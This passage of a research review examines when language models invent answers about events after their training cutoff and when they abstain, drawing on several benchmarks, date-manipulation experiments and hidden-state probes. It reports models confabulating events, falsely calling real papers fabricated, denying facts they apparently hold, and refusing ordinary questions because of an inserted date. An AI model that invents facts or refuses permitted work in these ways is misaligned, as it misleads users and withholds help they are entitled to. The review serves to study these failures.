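Pęzik and colleagues conclude that smaller models are more likely to invent recent events. They base this on the two Gemma models. The 27-billion-parameter version abstained on 46% of questions after its last drop, and the 4-billion-parameter version abstained on 13%.

Their results give this little support outside that pair. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 81% of questions after its drop, and the 70-billion-parameter version on 86%. The two gpt-oss models abstained on 28% and 32%, and Amazon's two Nova models on 86% and 91%. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, the small model in its family, abstained slightly more often than the large one, Claude 3 Opus (97% against 96%). The smaller model in a family usually abstains slightly less, but the differences between developers are far larger. Ministral 8B abstained on 92%, while Kimi K2, with a trillion parameters, abstained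 on 67%.

Post-training explains most of this variation better than size does. PLLuM is a further-trained version of Mistral Small 3.2, so the two models have the same size and much of the same training. Mistral Small attempted only 15 questions about events from 2025 and got all of them wrong. PLLuM earned points on 47 of its 252, so it attempted at least that many. Two DeepSeek models with 685 billion parameters each also differ widely. DeepSeek-V3-0324's scores last dropped in July 2024, and DeepSeek-R1-0528's fell in the same month. On questions after that drop, DeepSeek-V3-0324 abstained 93% of the time and DeepSeek-R1-0528 abstained 61% of the time.

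Small models can recall fewer facts, so they give more wrong answers if they attempt as many questions as larger ones. Whether they do seems to be mostly the developer's choice.

### Models without permission to abstain

All of these rates come from a prompt that forbids speculation and offers "I don't know" as a response. Few people include such instructions when they ask about recent events. Moon's experiments on small open models showed that mentioning abstention can sharply increase it, so GPT-4o's 99% rate may be partly due to the instruction. The prompt also requires the model to give only the answer, so it cannot offer a forecast and label it as a guess.

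*TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025) uses a more ordinary prompt, which asks for an answer in a set format and doesn't mention abstention. Its questions cover notable events from 2015 to April 2025, taken from Wikipedia's year-by-year pages for 22 countries and the world. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the questions from the news articles that those pages cite. There are 17,370 questions in English, and some were translated into 12 other languages.

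The nine models tested were about equally accurate on events from 2015–2017, 2018–2020 and 2021–2022. For 2023–2025, accuracy fell sharply and most models abstained much more often, even without being invited to. It is hard to derive a post-cutoff rate from these results, because the last period includes events from before and after the models' cutoffs. GPT-4o's stated cutoff is October 2023 and GPT-4.1's is mid-2024, so the training data for both should cover much of 2023. The difference in cutoffs also seems to explain most of GPT-4.1's lead in accuracy over GPT-4o, which was 14 percentage points on all events but only 2 on events before 2023.

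TiEBe also shows that abstention can depend on things unrelated to what the model knows. Qwen2-72B, an open Chinese model, abstained more often when Almeida and colleagues translated the same questions out of English. The Brazilian model Sabiá-3 abstained unusually often, even on events well before its stated cutoff. The grader marked abstentions as wrong, which lowered both models' accuracy scores, and readers cannot tell abstentions from invented answers by those scores alone.

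### Questions about the future, and the effect of reasoning training

Questions about events that have not happened yet should be easier to decline than questions about events that happened after the model's cutoff, because their wording usually shows that they are about the future. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on over 35,000 questions that call for abstention, drawn from 20 datasets. Some concern the future, such as which country will host the 2050 Olympics. Others have false premises, leave out necessary information or have answers that recently changed.

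The models did best on questions whose answers nobody knows. On one such set, which includes future events and unsolved problems, the best models abstained almost every time. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 79% of all questions of this type. These results are of little use for predicting how a model would answer the question about the September 2025 tennis semi-final, because a model can recognise a question about 2050 as unanswerable without any information about its own cutoff.

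The benchmark's questions on recent changes are closer to the post-cutoff problem. Kirichenko and colleagues compared the October and December 2024 versions of a regularly updated quiz, and treated a question as unanswerable if its correct answer had changed in between. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 95% of these questions. OLMo 7B, an older open model, invented an answer to one that asked for the latest president anywhere to lose a re-election bid. It named "President Hillary Clinton", who it said had run for re-election in 2016. The failure rate doesn't measure confabulation alone, because a model can also fail by giving the October answer, which is outdated but not invented.

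AbstentionBench probably understates how often models confabulate because of how it counts abstentions. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, judges each response, and its instructions allow an approximate answer with a disclaimer about the knowledge cutoff to count as an abstention. This is reasonable for an answer labelled as a forecast, but an invented match report could easily count too if it opens with a notice about training data. The judge agreed with human labels on 88% of a test sample. It is also told whether the question was supposed to be unanswerable, which could bias its judgments, although its instructions warn that this label may be wrong.

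Developers train reasoning models to write out their working before a final answer. In the most discussed result from AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues found that two of these models abstained less often than the ordinary models they were built from. Abstention fell from 66% to 46% when Llama 3.3 70B became DeepSeek R1 Distill, and from 71% to 43% when Qwen 2.5 32B became s1.1. The paper reports the average drop as 24%, but these figures show a drop of 24 percentage points, or roughly a third of the original rate. The models often expressed doubt in their working but still gave a definite answer.

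A plausible cause is that training on checkable problems never rewards an admission of ignorance. But direct evidence that this training reduces abstention is weaker than the headline result suggests. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, a family of open models released at each stage of post-training. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks lowered average abstention by 2 points in the 8-billion-parameter model and by 1 point in the 70-billion-parameter one. Becker and colleagues asked OLMo models for biographies and found that refusals rose slightly after the equivalent stage. OpenAI's o1, a commercial reasoning model, abstained on 66% of AbstentionBench's questions, close to GPT-4o's 69%.

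It's also unclear how far the result applies to recent events, because most of the datasets behind the average have nothing to do with dates. LLMLagBench gives mixed evidence. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, abstained far less than DeepSeek-V3 after the drop, which fits the result. But Grok-4, also a reasoning model, abstained more than its predecessor Grok-3 (77% against 58%). I think reasoning training can make a model answer too readily, and developers can offset this.

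### Real papers that models call fabricated

The benchmarks so far count denials together with other wrong answers. A test of citation checkers comes closest to measuring them separately. Scientific conferences have begun to screen submissions for invented references, sometimes with language models. A checker whose training data lacks a recent paper may label it nonexistent, falsely accusing the author who cited it of inventing the reference.

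*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tests whether models can tell valid bibliographic entries from hallucinated ones. The main set mixes real machine-learning papers, mostly from 2021 to 2023, with altered or invented ones. Another set has 300 real papers from 2024 and 2025 and 148 fakes. The relevant measure is the false-positive rate, the share of real papers that a model calls hallucinated. Models could also answer that they were uncertain, and the rate excludes those responses.

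GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41.1% of the real papers in the main set and 75.9% of those in the newer one. Eight of the twelve models tested wrongly flagged between 59.5% and 88.7% of the newer papers, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged a moderate share of them. Error rates for the two Anthropic models with the latest cutoffs barely differed between the sets. Claude Opus 4.7 had a rate of 7.2% on the main set and 7.3% on the newer one, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had rates of 12.7% and 12.0%.

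GPT-5.1 already rejected two in five of the older papers, so the rise of about 35 points is a better estimate of the effect of newer dates than the full 75.9%. That estimate also depends on the prompt. In a smaller test on 150 entries, rewording the prompt changed a model's false-positive rate by 10 to 37 points, although the ranking of the models stayed much the same.

These errors would make such a checker useless in practice. Suppose that 2% of the citations in a batch of submissions are fake. If GPT-5.1 caught every fake but also flagged 75.9% of the real papers, the share of its flags that were correct would be

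0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.759) ≈ 2.6%,

or about one in 38. At Opus 4.7's rate of 7.3%, it would be about one in five.

The two Claude models may have done so much better because they are better at recognising that an unfamiliar paper could be new, or because their training text runs later and included the papers. Kim and colleagues tested the second explanation by asking models to name a paper's authors from its title. The results for Opus 4.7 pointed away from memorisation, but Kim and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. The services also changed over time. When the main test was repeated in September 2026, Opus 4.7's false-positive rate on the same papers had more than doubled, from 7.2% to 15.4%. This change was much bigger than the difference in that rate between older and newer papers.

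Access to databases doesn't necessarily solve the problem. When GPT-5.1 was allowed up to five lookups per entry, it caught more fakes, but its false-positive rate on the main set rose from 41.1% to 47.8%. It tended to flag an entry as soon as one database had no match, and real papers, especially the newest ones, are often missing from one database or another. When reminded of their training cutoff, models wrongly flagged recent papers as fake less often, mostly because they answered that they were uncertain instead.

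### Subjects and newer models

None of these four benchmarks publishes separate post-cutoff abstention rates for politics, sport, products and science, so we can't tell from them whether models invent election results more readily than tennis scores or product launches. HALLMARK covers scientific papers, but its task is too different from LLMLagBench's news questions for a direct comparison.

A comparison of questions about match winners and dates of death would need to use attempt rates, meaning how often a model answers at all, because the winner of a match is much easier to guess than an exact date. A model that always guessed would be wrong about half the time on two-player matches and nearly always on dates of death, so it would seem more truthful about matches even though it behaved identically on both.

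Models recall events in some countries much less accurately than in others. In TiEBe, their accuracy on questions about 12 of the 22 countries was at least 20 points lower than on questions about the United States, and the gap reached 41 points for places such as the Democratic Republic of Congo. When Almeida and colleagues counted only events before 2023, nine countries were still at least 20 points behind. A model can therefore lack knowledge of Congolese politics from well before its cutoff date.

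Scores have been published for newer models, but few abstention rates have. As of August 2026, the LLMLagBench leaderboard included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, but no models released in 2026. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.02 out of 2 points on events from 2025. A model could get that score by declining to answer nearly every question, or by inventing nearly every answer and almost never being right. GPT-5 averaged 0.07 on the same events, all of which happened after its stated cutoff of September 2024. Since no answer can earn more than 2 points, GPT-5 must have attempted at least 3.5% of the questions, but it could have attempted any larger share.

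By contrast, Claude Opus 4.5's scores decline over several months, from 1.50 for December 2024 to 1.09 for January 2025, 0.62 for February and 0.21 for March. It scored zero for June 2025, although the leaderboard lists its stated cutoff as August 2025. Someone who relied on the stated date would expect the model to know June's news and would have no reason to doubt its answers about it.

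## Experiments that change the date, the stated cutoff or the facts supplied

Models in a benchmark differ in size, training and cutoff, so comparing them can't isolate what makes a model abstain. Researchers can get better evidence of the cause by keeping the model fixed and changing one part of its prompt. Developers already state the model's cutoff, today's date and sometimes a few recent facts in the system prompt (the hidden instructions that a model receives before the user's message), and researchers can vary each of these.

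### Naming a later cutoff

GPT-4o falsely denied that the US and Chinese presidents had met in 2023. When Paleka and colleagues asked the same question with the line "Your knowledge cutoff is November 2023" added to the system prompt, the model answered that Biden and Xi had met on 15 November in San Francisco, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The model was right, even though OpenAI gives its cutoff as October 2023 and it normally denies knowing of anything later.

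One explanation is that the training data included some text from November, but post-training taught the model to treat October as its limit. If so, "I don't know, because that was after my cutoff" can be untrue, because the model has the fact stored but does not give it when the event came after the cutoff it was trained to state.

Paleka and colleagues say they can't confirm this. News reports in October already discussed a November visit by Xi, so the model may have guessed the day. The summit week ran from 11 to 17 November, and a random choice among those days would be right one time in seven. A correct date therefore raises the odds of real recall by a factor of about seven at most. The wording also fits a guess, since the answer mentions "a planned meeting" and then reports the meeting as having happened. If the model did guess, the added line changed its answer from a denial to a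 confabulation that happened to be correct.

A single exchange can't show whether the model is recalling events. A fuller test would ask about events that nobody could have foreseen in October, such as the OpenAI board's dismissal of its chief executive on 17 November 2023, along with plausible but invented ones. If the model described the real events but not the invented ones when the prompt stated a later cutoff, it would have to be recalling them.

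The same ambiguity affects the benchmarks. GPT-4o may have abstained 99% of the time in LLMLagBench because it lacked the facts, or because it knew a few of them but had learned to decline questions about events after October. The difference matters only for events between the cutoff and the model's release.

### Changing today's date

A chat template is software that formats each conversation for a language model. Many templates insert the date from the computer's clock, whether or not anyone intends it. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) measured how much the inserted date changes a model's answers.

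The experiment tested six open models, with 3 to 24 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions, school mathematics, formatting instructions and programming. The right answers don't depend on the date, so if a model's answers change when the date does, the model is sensitive to the date line. Each model answered 96 questions per test. Repeating a test with the same date and settings produced exactly the same text.

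Switching between two dates in 2024–2026 changed a median of 6.6% of answers from right to wrong or the reverse, and 23.7% for one model on one test. Most of these changes cancelled out, so the median change in score was only 2.3 percentage points. Moving the date by a single day flipped 4.3% of answers, about as many as changing the number of questions processed at once (4.2%). Any small disturbance seems to change some answers when a model finds two options almost equally likely, so these results give little reason to think that the models were reasoning about the date.

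Zahran and colleagues searched about 3.7 million possible dates for those that most changed each model's output. A date in 1941 lowered Llama 3.2 3B's score on the multiple-choice test by 18.8 points, and one in 1963 lowered its score on formatting instructions by 20.8 points. The date 17 January 3846 lowered Llama 3.1 8B's multiple-choice score by 36.5 points. The other four models had no statistically significant losses, and no date in 2024–2026 caused a significant loss in any model.

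The Llama models mostly lost points by refusing to answer. Zahran and colleagues read all 41 of Llama 3.2 3B's answers that went from right to wrong when two dates in 1963 replaced the normal one. They found 25 refusals, of which only 6 mentioned the date, the year or the cutoff. One of these gave an invented cutoff of 1963 as the reason for refusing, although the prompt put the cutoff at December 2023. Most of the other refusals were generic, such as "I can't help with that", so a reader could not have told that the date was responsible.

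The model still had the knowledge it needed. When Zahran and colleagues scored the 1941 condition by the probability the model assigned to each answer letter, instead of by what it wrote, the loss shrank from 18.8 points to 5.2. This is clearer evidence than the Biden–Xi exchange that a model can decline to answer when it has the answer, because these questions were not about recent events and the model had answered them correctly under another date.

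The Llama template prints the model's cutoff directly above the date. Zahran and colleagues edited the cutoff line to see whether a conflict between the two caused the refusals.

| Cutoff line in the prompt | Points lost, multiple choice (date in 1941) | Points lost, formatting (date in 1963) |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 (original) | 18.8 | 20.8 |
| No cutoff line | 7.3 | 3.1 |
| Cutoff moved to 1900 | 0.0 | 5.2 |
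| Cutoff moved to 3000 | 7.3 | 12.5 |

Moving the cutoff to 1900 puts it before the supposed current date, as is normal, and removes most of the loss. The stated cutoff therefore influences whether this model abstains. The loss also falls when the cutoff is 3000, even though the current date still comes before the cutoff, so the order of the dates doesn't fully explain the loss. With Llama 3.1 8B, the exact day mattered more than the year, as 17 January 3846 caused a severe loss and 14 July 3846 caused none. Each figure in the table is based on only 96 questions.

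None of the study's questions concerned events after a cutoff, so it can't show whether supplying the right date makes a model confabulate less. It does give researchers a reason to record the date whenever they measure abstention. Zahran and colleagues examined eleven evaluation frameworks, and none fixed the date by default.

### The year a model names and the tense it writes in

All six templates in that study include both a cutoff and a date. A model can use them to recognise a post-cutoff question, but only if the date affects more than its answer to "What year is it?" In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues used verb tense to test whether it does.

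Their test gives a model the start of a sentence, "In [year] there", and looks at which verb it expects next. After "In 1960 there" the natural word is "was", and after "In 2040 there" it is "will". For each year, the researchers added up the probabilities of "was" and "were" and compared the total with that for "is", "are" and "will". The first year in which

*P*(was, were) < *P*(is, are, will)

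is where the model's writing stops treating years as past. They call it the associative current year; "tense year" is a shorter name. The five verbs account for over 90% of the probability on average, so the comparison leaves out little. Other sentence frames gave similar results, including ones where the verb comes before the year.

In 13 base models, the tense year differed from the real cutoff year by 0.85 years on average. It matched the cutoff year for four models, was early for eight and was a year late for one. A version that added the month had an average error of 0.75 years, but it put one model's current date in January 2029, five years too late.

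The small average error is less impressive than it seems. Five of the models have cutoffs in 2020 and the other eight in 2023, so someone who answered "2023" for every model would be off by only 1.15 years on average. Better evidence is that the two groups' tense years did not overlap, with 2019 or 2020 for models with a 2020 cutoff and 2021 to 2024 for those with a 2023 cutoff.

The tense year comes from patterns in the training text. OLMo2, an open model, was pre-trained in two stages on different text. Between the stages, the tense year of the 1-billion-parameter version moved from 2021 to 2023. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted how often each year appeared near each verb in samples of the same text, and the counts moved in the same direction.

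The year that a model names when asked for the current year has a different origin from its tense year. Before post-training, the 1-billion-parameter OLMo2 gave widely varying answers to ten versions of the question. After training on example answers, it named 2023 every time. A version trained on the same examples with 200 added to every year named 2223 as the current year, but its tense year was 2022.

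Stating the year in the prompt had much the same effect. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained a version of OLMo2-1B on examples that began with a line like "The current year is [year]", then tested it with that line for each year from 1900 to 2250. The model named the stated year in 94.6% of cases, but its tense year matched the stated year in 1.7%.

The 1.7% comes from 6 matches among 351 target years, most of which no user would enter. The model's tense year always stayed between 2019 and 2030, so only those 12 target years could have matched, and half of them did. Some of the six may be coincidences, since the tense year was already in that range. Even so, the 1.7% reflects how the model responds to years like 1950 or 2200 more than how it responds to a date a year or two after the cutoff.

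Larger models varied widely. The table shows how often each measure exactly matched the year in the prompt.

| Model | Year the model named | Tense year |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B, trained with a year line | 94.6% | 1.7% |
| OLMo2-7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | 53.3% |

In every model that reliably named the new year, verb tense matched that year much less often. Gemma 3 4B showed the reverse pattern, with the year implied by its tense matching more often than the year it named. Direct edits to OLMo2-1B's parameters could change either year but not both together, and the two seem to depend on different computations.

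### What tense implies for answers about later events

A model can use the date in its prompt to correctly answer "It is 2026", yet it may still write about 2025 as if it were in the future. Developers can't assume that adding the date makes a model account for the time between its cutoff and the present.

It is less clear that moving the tense year would help. Suppose a model with a January 2025 cutoff starts a sentence about the US Open that September. If its tense year is still 2024, it would naturally use "will" and be more likely to write a forecast. If the prompt moved the tense year to 2026, the model would naturally use "was", though it would have no more information about the tournament. A later date without later facts could therefore make the model more likely to invent a report. This is a hypothesis, because van Adrichem and colleagues didn't ask about post-cutoff events under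 different dates.

Two smaller tests, both on OLMo2 models, were closer to real questions about recent events. The first replaced the year with the name of an event, as in "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". Those games took place in 2026, after the models' 2023 cutoff. The models still favoured the past tense, as they did for nearly all of the 29 events, and the versions trained on example answers did so more strongly. Sentences of this form usually describe the past, so the grammar may explain much of the result. But a user who asks "Who won the semi-final?" also gives the model a past-tense sentence with no year. The larger tense test works because its prompts include the year, which many real questions about recent events lack.

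The other test asked about 18 facts that change over time, such as the latest winner of the Nobel Peace Prize or the host of the latest Summer Olympics, with three wordings for each. The researchers counted an answer as current if it was correct as of the 2023 cutoff.

Base models never abstained. They gave a current answer in 4% of cases, a real but older one in 81%, and an invented one in 15%. Models trained on example answers abstained on 54% of the questions and invented an answer to 5%, or 11% of those they attempted. Since this is close to the base models' 15%, the trained models invented less mainly because they answered less. Part of the difference may also come from the wording, because the base models had to complete a statement, such as "The most recent Nobel Peace Prize was awarded to", while the trained ones answered a question.

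Most of the base models' mistakes were outdated facts, although the newer facts should have been in the training text. When asked about the "most recent" event of some kind, these models seem to give an answer that was current when many of their training documents were written. If the question is about a particular match played after the cutoff, there is no older answer to give, so these rates probably understate how often the same models would invent the result.

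### Supplying facts about invented future events

Developers can also put the missing facts in the prompt. Paleka and colleagues cite reports that Anthropic did this in its Claude app, telling a model with a November 2024 cutoff about Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025. To study how models use such facts, researchers need events that no model could have learned about from its training text.

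Real news can be used as test material for only a year or two before newer models train on it. Altered old facts conflict with what a model has already learned. A model told that the United Kingdom is in Oceania, for example, has still been trained on much text connecting it with Europe. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (Zheng, Shao and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by inventing future events. Its benchmark, ParallelEvents, describes elections, tournaments, disasters and economic crises from 2030 to 2035. In one of them, Typhoon Kael strikes Japan with 130-knot winds and causes floods in Okinawa.

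Language models drafted the events using the structure of real ones, and people checked them and edited about 35% of the entries. The checkers made sure that wind speeds matched a storm's severity, that tournament brackets were valid, and that no two disasters struck the same place at once. Each question is about a single fact, a fact that takes several linked steps to work out, or an event's likely consequences.

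Zheng and colleagues first tried methods that search a database of the invented facts and pass the results to the model. With these methods, Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 72.53% of the questions, answered 17.09% correctly and got about 10% wrong. The researchers attribute the low accuracy to excessive abstention "even when relevant facts are present". If so, the model may not have used those facts because they concerned the 2030s.

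Other results from Zheng and colleagues suggest a simpler cause for the abstentions. They report that these search methods often failed to retrieve the relevant facts from the database, and abstaining was the right response when the model didn't have those facts. When they put facts directly into the prompt, the same model's accuracy averaged 63.32%. With 32 selected facts in the prompt, it answered 95.5% of the single-fact questions correctly, which would be very unlikely if it distrusted news from 2034.

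Questions about an event's consequences were harder. With facts in the prompt, three models averaged 32.65% accuracy on these questions and abstained on 44.13% of them. The facts didn't contain the answers, so the models had to infer what would probably follow from the event. A labelled forecast would therefore have been more useful than many of these abstentions.

### Training a model to answer some questions and decline others

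Zheng and colleagues next tried to train the new facts into the models' parameters without encouraging the models to make things up. Their method, Synapse, first trains a model on long synthetic news articles. It then trains the model on pairs of responses that GPT-4.1 wrote to the same question, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

| Subject of the question | Preferred response | Rejected response |
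|---|---|---|
| An event covered by the new facts | Reasoning followed by the correct answer | An invention, a needless abstention or an outdated answer |
| An event or detail that the facts don't cover | Abstention | An invention |

Inventing an answer is wrong in both rows, while abstaining is right in only one. A model can't satisfy both by always answering or always declining, so it has to learn which facts it knows. About 40% of the new pairs favoured abstention. Some of these were about unknown events, and others were about unreasonably specific details of known ones, such as the exact temperature during a hurricane. The scheme has no category for answers labelled as forecasts.

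After training on 542 facts, Llama 3.1 8B answered 73.67% of the answerable questions correctly with no facts in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues also gave the models 258 unanswerable questions about other events in the same years, later events and overly specific details. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 209 of them before training and 215 afterwards. Gemma 3 4B's abstentions rose from 172 to 193, but OLMo 3 7B's fell from 199 to 170.

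OLMo 3's extra errors show that teaching a model about some future events can make it more likely to answer questions about others, even when many of the examples reward abstention. General conversations made up half of the training mixture for these results, and they also affected abstention. When Zheng and colleagues left them out, Llama 3.1 8B abstained on only 178 of the 258 questions, 31 fewer than before any training.

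The dates also make these questions, like AbstentionBench's questions about the future, easier to decline than a question about last month's match. Real updates concern years that already appear in schedules and predictions in a model's training data, and a false answer about those years may be harder to distinguish from a stored fact.

### Models trained only on old text

Researchers can also study confabulation using models with a very early cutoff, because much is known about what happened after it. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford built Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on English text published before 1931, and described it in *Introducing talkie* (2026). The 1948 US presidential election falls after Talkie's cutoff, so researchers can ask about it without instructing the model to forget an outcome it has already learned.

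Talkie's chat training also differed from that of ordinary chatbots. According to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the makers' model page, the example answers came from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias. Another language model then judged Talkie's replies to improve how well it followed instructions. The books don't mention training data, so they can't have taught Talkie to say when its training data ends, as modern chatbots do, but the judging stage might have taught it something similar.

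When the subject is clearly the future, Talkie makes predictions. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that Talkie doubts there will be a second world war and imagines 2026 as a world of steamships, railways and penny novels. These forecasts are badly wrong, but in expecting more steamships the model was extending what it had read about.

Talkie has also stated a later event as fact. Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* quotes its statement that Franklin D. Roosevelt "was president of the United States from 1933 to 1937". Talkie's makers attribute this to later text that leaked into the training data despite their filtering. If they are right, the statement is recall rather than confabulation, though it is incomplete because Roosevelt stayed in office until 1945.

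The sentence alone is weaker evidence of a leak than it appears. Anyone in 1930 could have worked out from the election calendar that the next president would serve from 1933 to 1937. Only the name depended on later events, and Roosevelt was already a plausible candidate, having just won re-election as governor of New York by a wide margin. The makers' explanation is still more likely, because old documents often carry later introductions and catalogue notes. But the case is ambiguous in the same way as GPT-4o's answer about Biden and Xi.

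Levine and colleagues also measured how surprising later history is to Talkie, using the probability that a model trained on pre-1931 text assigned to short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. They report that surprise rises after the cutoff, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off, in a passage reproduced in Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts*. If large amounts of later text had leaked into the training data, the rise should have been smaller.

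Other models trained on old text show a similar pattern. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several of them by bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of text (roughly one character). Lower numbers mean better prediction. The base version of Talkie needs 1.138 bits per byte for text from before its cutoff and 1.605 for later text, an increase of 41%. The increase is 30% for the base version of TypewriterLM, which has a 1913 cutoff, and 40% for the base version of GPT-1900. It is 42% for Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model with a 2023 cutoff.

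Chat training barely changes these gaps. Later text is 42% harder to predict for the chat version of Talkie and 41% harder for the base version. But the gap alone doesn't determine how the model will answer a question. For example, Talkie could assign a low probability to every true account of the 1948 election and still name a winner in the past tense.

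## Measurements inside the model: what decides between inventing and abstaining

Changing the date or the facts in a prompt shows what makes a model abstain, but not how the model gets from the prompt to the answer. Researchers can also read and alter the numbers the model computes in between, which lets them check whether those numbers differ between invented answers and abstentions before the model writes its first word.

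### Hidden states, probes and steering

A language model processes a prompt in layers. After each layer, every word or piece of a word has a list of numbers called its hidden state. In Qwen3-1.7B, a small open Chinese model with 28 layers, each list has 2,048 numbers. The hidden state at the end of the prompt is especially useful because the model computes the first word of its answer from it.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight, adds up the results, and predicts "abstention" if the total is above a threshold. Researchers fit the weights on questions where they know whether the model abstained, then test the probe on other questions. If the probe predicts well, the hidden state contains information about whether the model will abstain, though the model may not use that information.

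Steering tests for use. The researcher chooses a direction *d*, which is another list of 2,048 numbers, and replaces the hidden state *h* with

*h* + *αd*

while the model is running. If a larger *α* produces more abstentions, and equally large pushes in random directions don't, then the direction affects whether the model abstains.

### The ConfabQA experiment

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) applied both methods to post-cutoff questions. Its test set, ConfabQA, has 784 questions on science, history, culture and cinema. Of these, 143 are about well-known facts from before the cutoff, 153 are about obscure facts from before it, and 488 are about later facts.

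The obscure group is there to separate ignorance from recency. If a test contains only famous old facts and new ones, the model gets most of the old questions right and most of the new ones wrong, so a probe that seems to detect ignorance may be detecting recent dates. The model often gets obscure old facts wrong too, even though its training text probably contained them, so including them means its errors are not confined to recent events. For example, when asked who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony, Qwen3-1.7B confidently named someone other than Rod Steiger, the correct answer.

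| Questions | Number | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known, before the cutoff | 143 | 89 | 0 | 54 |
| Obscure, before the cutoff | 153 | 51 | 0 | 102 |
| After the cutoff | 488 | 95 | 147 | 246 |

The last row has 95 correct answers, a surprisingly high number for facts that the model supposedly never saw. Fifty of them were in science, where Kazei suspects that post-training data included some recent news about OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. The label "after the cutoff" is also wrong for 107 of the 488 facts, which the test set itself dates before its stated cutoff of September 2024.

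The grading adds further uncertainty because Qwen3-1.7B marked its own answers against a key that nobody had verified for 400 of the post-cutoff questions. A later automated search flagged 22 of those 400 as wrong or based on a false premise, and 43 as ambiguous. An error in the key can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong, but it can't create an abstention, so the count of 147 abstentions is less affected than the 95 or the 246.

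The count of 147 abstentions has a different weakness because it includes some denials. One such answer was that "there is no Secretary of the Treasury" as of January 2025. A version of Google's Gemini with web search regraded all 784 answers, and its grades matched Qwen's on 87% of them. It reclassified 38 of the 147 abstentions as wrong answers and counted 12 other answers as abstentions, for a total of 121.

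ConfabQA has no sports questions. An early version did, but Qwen3-1.7B either answered wrongly or abstained on all 26, even when they were about famous results from before its cutoff. When asked who won the men's French Open in 2023, it answered that Alexander Zverev had beaten Novak Djokovic in the final, but Djokovic won that tournament. Kazei dropped the subject because a probe for correct answers can't be trained without examples of them.

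### A recent date or a missing fact?

Qwen3-1.7B gave 156 wrong answers about the period before its cutoff and never abstained. After the cutoff, it abstained on 147 of the 393 questions it failed to answer correctly, or 37%. If a lack of knowledge triggered abstention at the same rate in both periods, the model should have abstained on about 58 of the 156 earlier questions. Kazei concludes that this model abstains in response to a cue in the question that indicates a date after the cutoff, rather than an internal sign that the fact is missing.

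The questions contain such a cue, since nearly every post-cutoff question includes a year. A classifier given only simple features of the wording, such as the year and the number of words, can tell post-cutoff questions from earlier ones about 95% of the time.

The conclusion is hard to test within ConfabQA because almost every post-cutoff question contains a year. PopQA, the set of questions about entities of varying fame, provides an outside check, since its questions rarely mention a date and Qwen3-1.7B can answer only about 16% of them. If missing knowledge were enough to trigger abstention, the model should abstain often, but it abstained on only 39 of 2,264 questions (1.7%). This supports the date explanation, although those 39 cases show that a recent date isn't necessary for abstention.

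A recent date isn't enough to make the model abstain either. The model still attempted 70% of the post-cutoff questions, and most of those attempts were wrong. The attempt rate could be higher for ordinary questions, because 330 of the post-cutoff questions came from files designed to provoke abstention.

A cleaner test would change only the year in the question. ConfabQA already has suitable material, such as a template that asks who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in a given year, filled in with old and recent years. If the model answered wrongly for obscure old years and abstained for recent ones, the year would have to be the cause, because the rest of the question stays the same.

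Llama 3.2 3B also abstains on old facts that it can't recall. It abstained on 62.9% of its PopQA questions, with no recent date to prompt it. On ConfabQA it failed to answer 57 of the earlier questions correctly, and the published totals imply that about 25 of those failures were abstentions. The date explanation therefore fits Qwen but not Llama.

### What the probe adds to the question itself

Kazei trained a probe on the questions that each model failed to answer correctly, to predict from the hidden state whether the model would abstain or give a wrong answer. On Qwen3-1.7B the probe was right 89.4% of the time. Always predicting "wrong answer" would be right 73.2% of the time, and a classifier that used only the words of the question reached 82.0%, so the useful figure is the probe's margin of 7.4 percentage points over that classifier.

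| Model | Share of post-cutoff failures that were abstentions | Most common outcome | Question text | Hidden state | Margin over text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.4% | 73.2% | 82.0% | 89.4% | 7.4 points |
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.2% | 53.6% | 67.6% | 83.9% | 16.3 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5% | 91.9% | 93.6% | 95.8% | 2.2 points |

In Qwen and Gemma, the hidden state contains information about whether the model will invent an answer or abstain, beyond what can be predicted from the wording alone. For Qwen, the probe's margin over the wording alone rises to 9.6 points when only post-cutoff questions are included, so the probe isn't just separating new questions from old ones.

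For Llama, the probe's margin over the question text is within the noise, but the probe had little room to improve. Llama abstained on 475 of its 487 post-cutoff failures, so the question text was already enough to predict nearly every outcome. Its abstentions were less uniform on PopQA and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and there a probe beat the question text by 18 and 25 points, respectively.

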